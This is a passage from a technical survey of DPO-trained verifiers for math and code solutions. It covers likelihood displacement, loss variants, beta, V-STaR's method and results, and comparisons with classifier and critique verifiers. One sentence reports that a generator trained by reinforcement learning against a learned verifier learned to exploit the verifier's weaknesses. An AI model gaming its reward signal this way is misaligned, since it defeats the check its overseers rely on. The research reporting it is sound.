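There are reasons to expect this pattern. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) analyses the gradients and finds that DPO lowers the rejected response's probability faster than it raises the preferred one's. The problem is worse for mathematical solutions because correct and incorrect ones share many symbols and steps. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) finds that the updates from preferred and rejected texts opposed each other much more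 on competition mathematics than on film reviews or dialogues. The rejected solutions also had larger gradients, so lowering their probability can also lower the probability of the symbols and steps they share with preferred solutions. In a generator, the resulting fall in the preferred solution's probability is called likelihood displacement.

A verifier's ranking of solutions matters more than the fall in log-probability. Ranking by the log-ratio picks the correct solution (−3 against −13), but ranking by the raw log-probability after training picks the incorrect one (−38 against −40). Hosseini and colleagues report that V-STaR ranks candidates by their likelihood under the trained verifier, which is the raw score, even though the DPO loss trains the log-ratio.

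The two scores are closely related:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\hat r(x,y)/\beta$$

The raw score is thus the log-ratio plus the reference model's original log-probability. In the example, the incorrect solution started 12 units ahead, and training removed only 10. The raw ranking would become correct once the correct solution's lead in implicit reward passed 1.2, which corresponds to a loss below 0.263. With enough training on similar problems, the two rankings should mostly agree, though pairs with a large initial gap will take longest.

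*Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* describes the DPO loss as a smooth stand-in for counting wrongly ordered pairs, but the responses in each pair are ordered by their implicit rewards. As the 2024 paper explains, a positive margin means that the model separates the pair better than the reference model did, which doesn't guarantee that it gives the preferred response the higher probability. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* also cites evidence that DPO often improves preference accuracy only modestly, and suggests that the reference model's influence is partly responsible.

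Raw likelihood does have the advantage of needing only one model at test time, while the log-ratio requires a second pass through the reference model for every candidate. Raw likelihood also includes the reference model's probability, which may be useful because a solution with a very low one may well contain a strange step. V-STaR's verifiers improved accuracy substantially with the raw score, so the mismatch evidently didn't prevent them from working. Still, the loss trains the log-ratio, and comparing both scores on held-out problems would take little compute.

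### An upper bound from yes/no classification

Pairs aren't the only way to train the implicit reward. The simplest alternative is to treat it as the output of a yes/no classifier, with $\sigma(\hat r)$ as the predicted probability that a solution is correct. The classifier's loss on a pair would be $-\log\sigma(a)-\log\sigma(-b)$, which falls as the correct solution's reward rises and the incorrect one's drops. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, prove that this is always greater than the DPO loss:

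$$-\log\sigma(a-b)\;<\;-\log\sigma(a)-\log\sigma(-b)$$

The proof takes one line. Since $-\log\sigma(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, the right-hand side is the logarithm of

$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{b})=1+e^{b-a}+e^{-a}+e^{b}$$

while the left-hand side is the logarithm of $1+e^{b-a}$ alone. The two extra terms are positive, so the right-hand side is larger. (The printed proof puts these terms outside the logarithm, a slip that doesn't affect the result.) Training the classifier therefore minimises an upper bound on the DPO loss. If the classifier's loss is small, the DPO loss must be smaller still.

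A low DPO loss doesn't guarantee a low classifier loss. With the rewards from the example, −0.3 for the correct solution and −1.3 for the incorrect one, the DPO loss is 0.313 and the classifier's is 1.095. If the rewards fell to −10 and −20, the DPO loss would be almost zero and the classifier's would be 10. This is because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, while the classifier's loss is low only if the correct solution scores above zero and the incorrect one below it.

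Jung and colleagues narrow the gap by subtracting a constant from both rewards before classifying them. The best constant for a single pair is the midpoint of its two rewards. In the example this is −0.8, and subtracting it reduces the classifier's loss from 1.095 to 0.948. In practice they use the midpoint between the average reward of the good responses and that of the bad ones, updated during training. They compared the losses on two models and two preference datasets, with GPT-4 as the judge. The plain classifier loss did worse than DPO. Subtracting the constant improved it in all four combinations of model and dataset, and it then beat DPO in two of them. These were chat models, so the results give little evidence about how a verifier's ranking would change.

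The main advantage of training a verifier by classification is that it can also use problems the generator never solves. However, incorrect solutions come disproportionately from hard problems, so a classifier can reduce its loss by learning to recognise hard problems, which doesn't help it choose between solutions to the same problem. DPO avoids this shortcut because it compares a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, so any part of the score that depends only on the problem cancels.

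Jung and colleagues correct a similar imbalance in user feedback, where praise and complaints tend to come from different kinds of request. They weight each bad response by how common its prompt is among the good responses, divided by how common it is among the bad ones. But incorrect solutions to a problem with no correct solutions would get a weight of about zero, so the correction would discard most of the extra data that made classification attractive.

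### What breaks when the labels are certain

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that preferences are probabilistic. If 80% of people prefer one response to another, the best-fitting reward gap is $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. But an answer check always marks 21 as right and 11 as wrong, so the correct solution is preferred with probability 1, and no finite reward gap gives exactly that probability.

| Probability that the preferred response wins | Best-fitting reward gap | Gap in log-ratio at β = 0.1 |
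|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4 | 14 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 29 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 46 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 69 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that if a response always loses, the best model gives it a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. The KL term is meant to keep the trained model near the reference model, but when labels are certain it fails to do so at any strength. Human preferences can cause the same problem when data are scarce. If 80% of people prefer a response, three judges will all choose it about half the time, and the data will then look certain.

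The infinite gap also has to come mostly from lowering the implicit reward of incorrect solutions. A probability can't exceed 1, so a correct solution that starts at a log-probability of −37 can never have an implicit reward above 3.7 when $\beta=0.1$, but an incorrect solution's log-probability can fall without limit. Once the correct solution's reward can't rise much further, the loss can keep falling only if incorrect solutions become ever less probable.

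According to the 2026 review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training, which makes it easier to overfit than PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add that RLHF benefits somewhat accidentally from regularising its reward models. These are also trained on labels that carry no uncertainty, but regularisation keeps their rewards finite, which lets the separate KL penalty remain effective.

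That comparison is about generators, and it's less damaging for a verifier. Nobody trains a second model against the verifier's score here, and a reward model with an added output would face the same infinite gap if it trained on the same pairs. A correct answer is also certainly better than an incorrect one, so a large gap isn't wrong in itself. The danger is that once the verifier has learned whatever general signs of error it can, it can keep lowering the loss by memorising individual solutions.

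Mislabelled pairs make this worse. If the answer check rejects a correct answer because of its format, the loss still pushes towards an infinite gap between the scores of two correct solutions. The gradient also gives such pairs more weight, because the verifier's scores will tend to disagree with the label.

A second problem concerns solutions that aren't in the training data. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 50% each and the third zero, and the training data contain a single pair, in which the first answer is preferred to the second. RLHF moves all the probability to the first answer. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer's probability is zero, so a model that gives 10% to the first answer and 90% to the third also minimises it. Real language models never give an answer a probability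 of exactly zero, but when training makes incorrect solutions less probable, other solutions must become more probable. If those include a kind of mistake that isn't in the training pairs, the verifier will score that mistake highly at test time.

Several remedies change the loss. The one that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the endless push with a finite target. Writing $h$ for the correct solution's log-ratio minus the incorrect one's, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* gives the loss for a pair as

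$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

where $\tau$ plays a similar role to $\beta$. With $\tau=0.1$, the target is 5. The pair in the example has $h=10$, so IPO would push the two solutions back towards each other. But, as the 2023 paper observes, IPO controls only the ratio between the two responses and not how far each one's probability moves. Log-probabilities of −40 and −33 would satisfy it perfectly, with both solutions less probable than at the start.

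In this example, IPO also conflicts with V-STaR's ranking by raw likelihood. A verifier that met the IPO target exactly would have a log-ratio gap of 5, which is too small to offset the initial disadvantage of 12, so it would still rank this pair wrongly. IPO makes more sense with the log-ratio as the score.

Another option is to add SFT on the correct solutions, which directly helps keep their probability high. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) lists this among the variants of DPO with theoretical guarantees against over-optimisation. Those guarantees require the data to cover only the responses of one good model, not those of every possible model. Adding SFT seems well suited to verifiers because Cobbe and colleagues found that continued next-token training improved their verifier's scoring. The case for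 replacing that training with DPO relied on DPO keeping the model close to the reference model, and labels that are certain weaken this constraint.

### Beta, early stopping and solution length

When the labels are certain, $\beta$ does not affect where training would eventually end, but it does affect the path training takes. The loss reaches 0.313 at a log-ratio gap of 10 with $\beta=0.1$, and at a gap of only 2 with $\beta=0.5$. A higher $\beta$ gives each pair a larger gradient at first and a much smaller one later. Before any scaling by the optimiser, the gradient with $\beta=0.5$ starts five times as large as with $\beta=0.1$, but by a gap of 10 it is about an eighth as large. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, with little tuning.

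Once training is over, $\beta$ makes no difference to the ranking, since it multiplies every candidate's log-ratio by the same number.

$\beta$ reflects both the strength of the KL penalty and the noise in the labels, though it is often described as only the first. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the two, so the same $\beta$ could reflect a strong penalty with noisy labels or a weak penalty with decisive ones. On this reading, the near-certain labels of an answer check would call for a very large $\beta$. The loss would then almost vanish as soon as the correct solution scored slightly higher than the incorrect one, and the verifier would barely move from the reference model. This is a good reason to choose $\beta$ by experiment.

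*SP^2DPO* (2026) argues for setting $\beta$ separately for each pair, based on the pair's content and reliability. This could help with solutions that the answer check may have mislabelled, but it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower $\beta$ for them. A larger $\beta$ stops the updates from a pair after a smaller change in the model, while a smaller $\beta$ makes those updates weaker from the start. Leaving out doubtful pairs is simpler than choosing a $\beta$ for them.

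The loss never reaches its minimum, so we have to decide when to stop training. The training loss is a poor guide because a low value could come from memorised solutions, but it is easy to interpret. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* shows that $\log 2$ minus the loss measures how much better the model predicts the labels than a coin toss does. A loss of 0.313 corresponds to a probability of 73% for the right order, and the loss of 0.684 in Zhang's experiment on pairs of right answers corresponds to 50.5%.

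A verifier's ability to solve problems is an equally poor guide. Hosseini and colleagues tracked V-STaR's verifier during training with three values of $\beta$. Its accuracy at generating solutions began to fall after a small number of updates, while best-of-64 accuracy rose significantly within 2,000 updates. Someone who tracked only generation accuracy would have stopped training too early. It is better to measure how accurately the verifier chooses among several solutions to held-out problems, using the same score as at test time.

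Every additional token lowers a solution's raw log-probability, so scoring by it favours short solutions, including ones that leave out a necessary step, such as Dean's incorrect solution. The log-ratio largely removes this bias because the reference model's log-probability also falls with length.

Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens is another way to correct for length. Oh and colleagues use this kind of average in their training objective. If the correct solution in the example had 80 tokens and the incorrect one 50, their average log-probabilities after training would be −0.50 and −0.76, and the raw ranking would be correct. But averages are also biased, because predictable text, such as a restatement of the question, can raise them, and a single bad step counts for less in a longer solution.

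Long solutions are a problem for the log-ratio too. Suppose that training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.01 on average, regardless of correctness. Over a solution of 100 tokens, this lowers the log-ratio by 1, which is small next to a mistake that lowers it by 10. Over 10,000 tokens, it lowers the log-ratio by 100, so a candidate that is 10% shorter scores 10 higher because of its length alone, which is enough to cancel out the mistake. GSM8K solutions are short, so V-STaR's experiments mostly avoided this problem. A DPO verifier for the much longer solutions of recent reasoning models would need testing on candidates of very different lengths.

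## A full run and its results: V-STaR

Hosseini and colleagues tested V-STaR on school mathematics and short programming exercises. Their baselines largely separate the effects of the verifier, the repeated rounds and the extra test-time samples.

### The algorithm

The method needs a pretrained model and a set of training problems with solutions. It builds up two sets of data, one for the generator and one for the verifier, and both include the original solutions as correct examples. A full run has six steps:

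1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on the original solutions. The result is the first generator, and later also the reference model for DPO.
2. Have the current generator write 16 solutions to every training problem.
3. Label each solution as correct or incorrect with the answer check.
4. Add the correct solutions to the generator's data. Add all the solutions, with their labels, to the verifier's data.
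5. Fine-tune the pretrained model on the enlarged generator's data to get the next generator. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been three rounds of sampling.
6. Pair correct with incorrect solutions from the verifier's data, and train a copy of the first generator on the pairs with DPO. This copy is the verifier.

At test time, the last generator writes the candidate solutions and the verifier ranks them.

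In one of Hosseini and colleagues' examples, Andy walks 50 metres from home to school, comes home again and then goes to the market. He walks 140 metres in all, and the question is how far the market is from his home. One solution subtracts 100 metres for the trip to school and back, and correctly gets 40. Another subtracts only 50 and gets 90. The correct solution goes into the training data for both the generator and the verifier. The incorrect one goes only into the verifier's data, where it can form a pair with the correct one.

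As in STaR, every generator starts from the pretrained model, so one generator can influence the next only through the solutions it adds to the training data. *AdaSTaR* (2025) calls this resetting and contrasts it with later methods that keep fine-tuning the latest model.

V-STaR trains the verifier last because the system doesn't need it until test time. The answer check labels all the training solutions. Training the verifier last also lets a single training run use the mistakes from all three rounds.

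This order leaves a mismatch. The last generator trains on correct solutions from all three rounds, so the verifier has to rank that generator's solutions without having trained on any of them. Repeating the loop should reduce the mismatch. With only one round, all the verifier's examples would come from the first generator, which makes cruder mistakes. Hosseini and colleagues expect better generators to produce incorrect solutions that are harder to spot, and so more useful for training.

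### Models, tasks and baselines

Hosseini and colleagues used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA2 and CodeLLaMA, open models that Meta released in 2023. They trained only small LoRA adapters for both the generators and the verifiers.

V-STaR trained its mathematics models only on GSM8K and tested them on GSM8K's test problems and 150 problems from MATH. It trained its programming models on MBPP and tested them on MBPP's test problems and HumanEval, another set of short programming tasks. MATH and HumanEval therefore measure transfer to problems from a different source.

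Three rounds of 16 samples give 48 solutions per training problem, or about 360,000 in total for GSM8K. For MBPP, the first 16 solutions to each problem came from the pretrained CodeLLaMA, prompted with three worked examples, instead of from the usual fine-tuned generator.

| Method | Samples per training problem | Generator learns from | DPO verifier | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | none | original solutions | no | pass@1 |
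| RFT | 48 in one round | original and correct sampled solutions | no | pass@1 |
| STaR, several samples | 16 in each of 3 rounds | original and correct sampled solutions | no | pass@1 |
| SFT with verifier | 48 in one round | original solutions | yes | best-of-64 |
| V-STaR, one round | 48 in one round | original and correct sampled solutions | yes | best-of-64 |
| V-STaR | 16 in each of 3 rounds | original and correct sampled solutions | yes | best-of-64 |

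The STaR baseline differs from the original STaR method, which sampled one solution per problem in each round. The baseline uses the same generator as V-STaR, so the two differ only at test time.

For best-of-64, Hosseini and colleagues drew 128 candidates per test problem and calculated the average accuracy over every possible choice of 64.

### The gains and where they come from

V-STaR beat the STaR baseline and the SFT generator with a verifier by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming. It was ahead at both model sizes and on all four test sets.

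The comparison with STaR is uneven because STaR gets one attempt at each problem, while V-STaR chooses from 64. The SFT baseline with a verifier also chooses from 64, so V-STaR's gain over that baseline comes from better training. But the baseline has both a weaker generator and a verifier trained on only one round of data, so this comparison doesn't show which difference matters more.

In one MBPP run, the generator solved 46.3% of the problems with a single sample and no verifier, and 53.2% when the verifier chose from 64 samples. That gain of about 7 points needed both the verifier and the extra samples.

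Majority voting helps to separate the effect of the verifier from the effect of the extra samples, because it picks the most common final answer from the same candidates without a verifier. On GSM8K, the 7B version of V-STaR did far better than majority voting with up to 64 candidates, so its advantage there didn't come from the extra samples alone.

Voting fails when a generator tends to make the same mistake. In one test problem, Wendi has 20 chickens that each eat three cups of feed a day. She gives the flock 15 cups in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, and the question is how many cups are left for the last meal. The most common answer was 2, from dividing the 40 cups already given by the 20 chickens. V-STaR's verifier chose a solution that subtracted 40 from the day's total of 60 to get 20.

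Programming has no such control. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so there is no common answer to count.

The effect of repeated rounds is easier to isolate, since V-STaR and its one-round version use the same number of training samples and the same measure. The three-round version did better on all the test sets. On MBPP, replacing the first verifier with the third improved accuracy more than replacing the first generator with the third. This suggests that the loop helped mainly by giving the verifier better data, which is what we would expect given the mismatch between the verifier's training data and the last generator.

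None of the baselines ranks candidates by the untrained reference model's probabilities. This would be a useful control because a language model's probabilities contain some information about which solutions are correct, even before any verifier training.

*Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) included this control with newer models. Three generators wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem in MATH-500. Their average accuracy with a single sample was 39.1%. Choosing among the solutions by their likelihood under Llama 3.1 8B, with no further training, raised the average to 45.8%. Training that model with DPO on correct and incorrect solutions raised it to 50.4%. More than half of the improvement therefore came before any verifier training. The share could be smaller for V-STaR, because Llama 3.1 was stronger than V-STaR's models and already had preference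 training.

In the same experiments, Yuan, Li and colleagues tried scoring solutions with a DPO verifier's raw likelihood, as V-STaR does, instead of the log-ratio. Leaving out the reference model in this way did not reduce accuracy. This supports V-STaR's method only indirectly, because they scored each solution by its worst step instead of adding up the whole solution.

### Larger models and small test sets

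Hosseini and colleagues also compared their 7B systems with much larger models. V-STaR scored higher on GSM8K than LLaMA2 70B prompted with eight worked examples. In programming, it came close to CodeLLaMA 34B, which solved 55% of MBPP and 48% of HumanEval with no examples in its prompt.

The larger models had no fine-tuning on these tasks and only one attempt at each problem. If compute per token grows in proportion to parameter count, 64 samples from a 7B model take over six times as much compute as one from a 70B model, not counting the compute for scoring them. V-STaR's accuracy levelled off at about 16 samples, though, which would take only 1.6 times as much.

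The transfer results call for some caution. All 150 MATH problems are from the easiest of the benchmark's five difficulty levels, and Hosseini and colleagues kept only those with a plain number as the answer. A score near 50% on 150 problems has a 95% margin of error of about ±8 points. Testing two methods on the same problems reduces the uncertainty in the difference between their scores, but a gain of a few points could still be chance.

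GSM8K is now too easy to show much benefit from a verifier. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports 97.8% for Qwen3, so a verifier could add only about two points. V-STaR's results show that the method helped weak models on problems they often got wrong, but they provide little evidence of how much it would help a current model on problems that are hard for it.

Another limit is that Hosseini and colleagues used LoRA to save compute. They suspected that training all the weights would give larger gains, but they didn't test this.

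### DPO against a classifier verifier

Hosseini and colleagues tested the choice of loss by training a classifier verifier on the same solutions as the one-round DPO verifier. On GSM8K, the classifier failed to make good use of more than 4 candidates. On MBPP, it did worse than the DPO verifier when given more than 16 candidates. They concluded that DPO trains verifiers more effectively.

That conclusion is broader than the evidence. Both verifiers were trained with LoRA, which may have put the classifier at a disadvantage because it has to learn a new output, while a DPO verifier uses probabilities that the model already computes. Cobbe and colleagues' classifier verifier worked well with 100 candidates on the same benchmark, so failure beyond 4 candidates isn't typical of the approach.

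Later comparisons have been mixed. In *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), verifiers that answer "Yes" or "No" beat DPO verifiers but only matched or slightly beat classifiers. Hosseini ran the DPO and classifier baselines. DPO did best among the losses that Yuan, Li and colleagues tried, but those losses all trained the same kind of implicit reward, and none trained a classifier with an added output.

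### The number of candidates

Hosseini and colleagues extended the test on GSM8K to up to 1,000 candidates per problem. V-STaR stayed ahead of majority voting, but its lead shrank slightly when there were more than 64 candidates. Cobbe and colleagues had seen a similar decline. With more candidates, the verifier has more correct solutions to choose from, but also more chances to score a wrong one too highly.

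The point at which extra candidates stop helping depends on the verifier and the problems. *AgentV-RL* (2026) compared several verifiers on MATH-500 with 32, 64 and 128 candidates. Math-Shepherd, an older verifier, scored 66.6% at every candidate count, while a new one built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 73.8% to 79.0%. On GSM8K, the new verifier rose only from 93.0% to 93.3%. V-STaR's plateau at 16 candidates may therefore be due as much to GSM8K and MBPP as to the method.

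Hosseini and colleagues also tried weighted voting, which adds up the verifier's scores for all candidates with the same answer. It did no better than taking the top-scoring candidate. Later work mostly found that weighted voting does help. In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) found that it beat both plain voting and best-of-k with 8 or more candidates on AIME problems. Zhang and colleagues also got better results by combining scores with votes, as did Yuan, Li and colleagues.

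The scale of the scores may explain the difference. V-STaR scores a candidate by the probability of the whole solution, and these probabilities often differ by large factors. If one candidate has a log-probability of −30 and five others have −34, the first outweighs the five combined by about 11 to 1. Adding up such scores therefore nearly always gives the same answer as taking the top candidate. Sareen and colleagues instead used the probability of the word "Yes", which lies between 0 and 1, so several good candidates can outweigh a single excellent one.

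### A fourth round and a verifier in the loop

On MBPP, Hosseini and colleagues ran a fourth round, which improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. MBPP has 500 test problems, so this is about one or two more correct answers.

A likely reason is that the training problems had stopped producing useful mistakes. By the fourth round, the generator has trained on earlier generators' correct solutions to the same problems, so it will solve more of them each time. A problem with no incorrect solutions adds no new mistakes to the verifier's data. New training problems might have made a fourth round more worthwhile, but the experiment didn't include any.

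Lanchantin and colleagues later found stronger evidence that fresh samples help when training a generator with DPO. Versions that regularly drew new solutions from the current model did significantly better on mathematics than one trained on a fixed set of pairs.

In another MBPP experiment, Hosseini and colleagues trained a verifier in every round and used it to filter the data. The generator wrote 64 solutions to each problem. Of those that passed the answer check, only the 8 with the highest verifier scores went into the data, along with incorrect solutions, up to a total of 16 per problem. After three rounds, this gave the pass@1 of 46.3% and best-of-64 of 53.2% mentioned above. Hosseini and colleagues judged that the filtering brought no substantial gain, even with four times as many samples per round.

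The filter could only choose among solutions that were already correct, which limited how much it could help. It also kept the correct solutions that the verifier scored highly and dropped those it scored low, though the dropped ones could have been the most useful for training the next verifier. It would be interesting to test a filter that keeps some low-scoring correct solutions, but Hosseini and colleagues tried only one rule on one task and left other options to future work.

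Some other ways of using a verifier during training have produced better results. *Self-Trained Verification* reports that putting a verifier in the loop while training a generator raised the generator's pass@1, and that some of the gain remained when the generator was run without the verifier. But a verifier with more influence over training can also do more damage. When *From Accuracy to Robustness* used a trained verifier to supply rewards in reinforcement learning, average accuracy on mathematics fell from 58.7% to 55.5% because the generator learned to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. V-STaR's filter was safer because every solution also had to pass the answer check.

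### The verifier as a generator

A DPO verifier is still a complete language model, so it can write solutions as well as score them. If it did both well, V-STaR could use one model instead of two.

Training made the 7B verifier better at judging solutions but worse at writing them. When Hosseini and colleagues tracked it on GSM8K, its best-of-64 accuracy rose while its pass@1 soon fell.

This result counts against the idea that DPO can replace both losses in Cobbe and colleagues' verifier. If staying close to the reference model could replace next-token training, the verifier should have solved problems about as well as the reference model. It lost that ability early on, though it still ranked solutions well. DPO was therefore a good substitute for the loss that predicts correctness but a poor one for next-token training.

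Yuan, Li and colleagues tested a newer model on harder problems and found the same split between solving problems and choosing solutions. Llama 3.1 8B solved 45.2% of MATH-500 before verifier training and 25.8% after training with DPO, although the DPO model was their best verifier on average. They also tried KTO, a related loss that learns from individual labels instead of pairs. The KTO verifier solved 46.6% of the problems, slightly more than the original model, but it was the worst of the four main verifiers at choosing solutions.

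These experiments don't show that DPO always harms a generator. Hosseini and colleagues trained this model to rank solutions on a fixed set of pairs, and their loss had no term to keep the probability of correct solutions high. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) applied DPO to the generator itself, added a term that raises the probability of the correct solution in each pair, and found that this term was crucial. In *HS-STaR* (2025), self-training with DPO beat self-training on correct solutions alone in most settings, with a relative gain of 2.7% on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

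A model can learn to verify solutions without getting worse at solving problems. Sareen and colleagues, including Hosseini and two other V-STaR authors, developed a method that trains one model for both tasks. The model learns to solve problems by reinforcement learning, and learns from the same solutions to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct. Its pass@1 was higher than with reinforcement learning alone, at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The separate "Yes" or "No" probably helps, because a solution's score isn't tied to the model's probability of writing it, as it is in DPO.

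## Choosing between DPO, classifier and written-critique verifiers

DPO can train a verifier from solutions labelled correct or incorrect. The same data can also train a classifier, which has an added output for correctness, or a generative verifier, which answers in words and may write a critique first. Studies disagree about which works best, partly because the result depends on which model wrote the solutions and how much compute the verifier can use.

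### How each verifier computes its score

A DPO verifier scores a solution by the probabilities it assigns to the solution's tokens, using either the log-ratio against the reference model or, as in V-STaR, the raw log-probability.

A classifier uses the list of numbers that the model computes internally after reading the problem and the solution, called the hidden representation $h(x,y)$. The added output multiplies these numbers by trained weights $w$, adds them up and converts the total into a probability:

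$$s(x,y)=\sigma\big(w\cdot h(x,y)\big)$$

A generative verifier reads the problem, the solution and a question $q$, such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". Its score is the probability it gives to "Yes" as the next token. If it writes a critique $c$ before answering, the score also depends on what the critique happens to notice, so the verifier can write $K$ critiques and average:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p\big(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,c_i,q\big)$$

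| Verifier | Training data | Work for each candidate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem | One model reads it, or two for the log-ratio |
| Classifier | Solutions with individual labels | One model reads it |
| Yes/No | Solutions with individual labels | One model reads it |
| Written critique | Labelled solutions, each with at least one critique | One model reads it and writes K critiques |

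A model can read a finished solution quickly because it can process all the tokens at once. It has to write a critique one token at a time, so written-critique verifiers are by far the slowest option.

The reference model adds proportionally less GPU time when the generator is larger. Yuan, Li and colleagues measured this with verifiers of about 8 billion parameters. With an 8-billion-parameter generator, generating and scoring the candidates took 2.4 times as much GPU time as generation alone when the verifier used the log-ratio, and 1.7 times as much when it needed only one model. With a 70-billion-parameter generator, the figures were 1.22 and 1.11.

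### GenRM and the value of a critique

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared these types of verifier, including their own generative verifier, GenRM, on school arithmetic and word puzzles. For the arithmetic, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 GSM8K training problems. The training set included at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions per problem. The verifiers were Gemma models, Google's smaller open models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

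Training the critique verifier also required written critiques. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini write them, and showed it a second solution that reached the right answer, which made mistakes in the first much easier to find. They kept only the critiques whose verdict matched the label. Without the second solution, many useless critiques would have passed this filter, because a model that guesses matches the label half the time. They also dropped any solution where most of the critiques disagreed with the answer check, which should remove some false positives and some right answers in unusual formats.

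They trained the verifier by SFT on the critiques and verdicts, and mixed in SFT on correct solutions with a smaller weight (a quarter for GSM8K). Adding solutions improved verification, though too many made it worse. This agrees with Cobbe and colleagues' finding that next-token training helps a verifier. Combining the two kinds of training is easy here because verdicts and solutions are both ordinary text.

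With 32 critiques per candidate, the largest verifier raised Gemini's accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 28% to 44.6%, although the verifier was trained only on GSM8K.

Those figures compare a single sample with the best of many, so they include gains that another verifier would also have produced. On a set of university-level algebra questions, Gemini's single-sample accuracy was 37.9%. A classifier raised it to 50.0% and the critique verifier raised it to 53.5%, so most of the improvement was possible without critiques. On MATH, though, the critique verifier matched the classifier's best-of-32 accuracy with 6.4 times fewer candidates.

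One example shows the kind of error critiques catch. Tim replaces his 60-dollar cable package with Netflix at 10 dollars and two other services that normally cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution uses 10 dollars as the price of the pair instead of each service, so its discounted total for the two is 8 dollars instead of 16. The classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999, while the critique verifier gave it 0.0015.

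The critiques contain mistakes. In another example, a solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours to get a percentage. The critique rightly objects, but it also marks the previous step as wrong, then recalculates it and gets the same number. Such mistakes are a good reason to average over several critiques and not to treat a correct verdict as proof that the critique is sound.

### Why DPO won one comparison and lost another

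Hosseini and colleagues trained a DPO verifier that outperformed their classifier, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests, a DPO verifier did worse than the Yes/No verifier and probably worse than the classifier too.

Inexperience with DPO is an unlikely explanation, because V-STaR's first author also ran Zhang and colleagues' DPO baselines. The choice of score doesn't explain it either, because both studies ranked solutions by raw log-probability, which Zhang and colleagues found worked better than the log-ratio.

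The classifiers differed more. V-STaR's classifier used LoRA adapters, which may have limited its performance. Zhang and colleagues' classifier took its score from a special token already in the model's vocabulary, and they searched over many learning rates and other settings. V-STaR's result may therefore be due more to a weak classifier than to a strong DPO verifier.

Which model wrote the solutions could also matter. In V-STaR, the generator and the verifier were versions of the same model, whereas Zhang and colleagues had Gemma judge Gemini's solutions on GSM8K. Using a different model could hurt a DPO verifier in particular, because its score would partly depend on how unlikely Gemma is to produce Gemini's phrasing.

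Yuan, Li and colleagues' results fit this idea only loosely. They trained a DPO verifier on solutions by Llama 3.1 8B. With 64 candidates from the same model, it reached 57.0%, while the best verifier from outside their own method reached 55.8%. With candidates from two other generators, one of the outside verifiers was ahead by about a point, which is only a handful of problems on MATH-500. In Zhang and colleagues' word puzzles, DPO lost although Gemma had written the solutions there too. The test puzzles were longer than the training ones, so the text still differed from what the verifier had been trained on.

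Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so the weak classifier in V-STaR is only the most likely explanation.

### Recognising a solution without being able to write it

Another common explanation is that a DPO verifier has to learn to solve problems, while a classifier only has to check solutions. Razin and colleagues prove that this needn't be so by constructing an example.

Suppose the reference model writes a correct solution with probability $p$, and we want every correct solution to score at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one. One way to build such a verifier is to multiply the probability of every correct solution by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leave the incorrect ones alone, and divide everything by

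$$Z=1+p\,\big(e^{\delta/\beta}-1\big)$$

so that the probabilities add up to 1. When we compare two solutions, $Z$ cancels, and the correct one leads by exactly $\delta$. The chance of writing a correct solution is now $p\,e^{\delta/\beta}/Z$, which is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times what it was. That is the factor of about 22,000 given earlier for a margin of 1 and $\beta=0.1$.

The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment is an extreme case of this, because valid routes are easy to check but believed to be very hard to find in general. The model recognised valid routes accurately but could not write one, even for the networks it had trained on.

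The theorem is less comforting for problems that the reference model can often solve. If every correct solution leads every incorrect one by at least $\delta$, then every correct solution's probability has grown by at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as much as any incorrect one's. The same must hold for the totals. Writing $P$ for the verifier's own chance of solving the problem,

$$\frac{P}{1-P}\;\ge\;e^{\delta/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

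If the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time, a DPO verifier with the same margin and $\beta$ would have to solve it at least 99.98% of the time, so a perfect DPO verifier for school arithmetic would also generate correct solutions almost every time.

In practice, the DPO verifiers trained by V-STaR and by Yuan, Li and colleagues became worse at solving problems. On some problems they must therefore score certain incorrect solutions above correct ones, probably including the incorrect solutions they now tend to write. This does little harm as long as the candidates come from a separate generator that rarely writes such solutions, but it is a reason to be careful about using a DPO verifier on solutions from a very different model.

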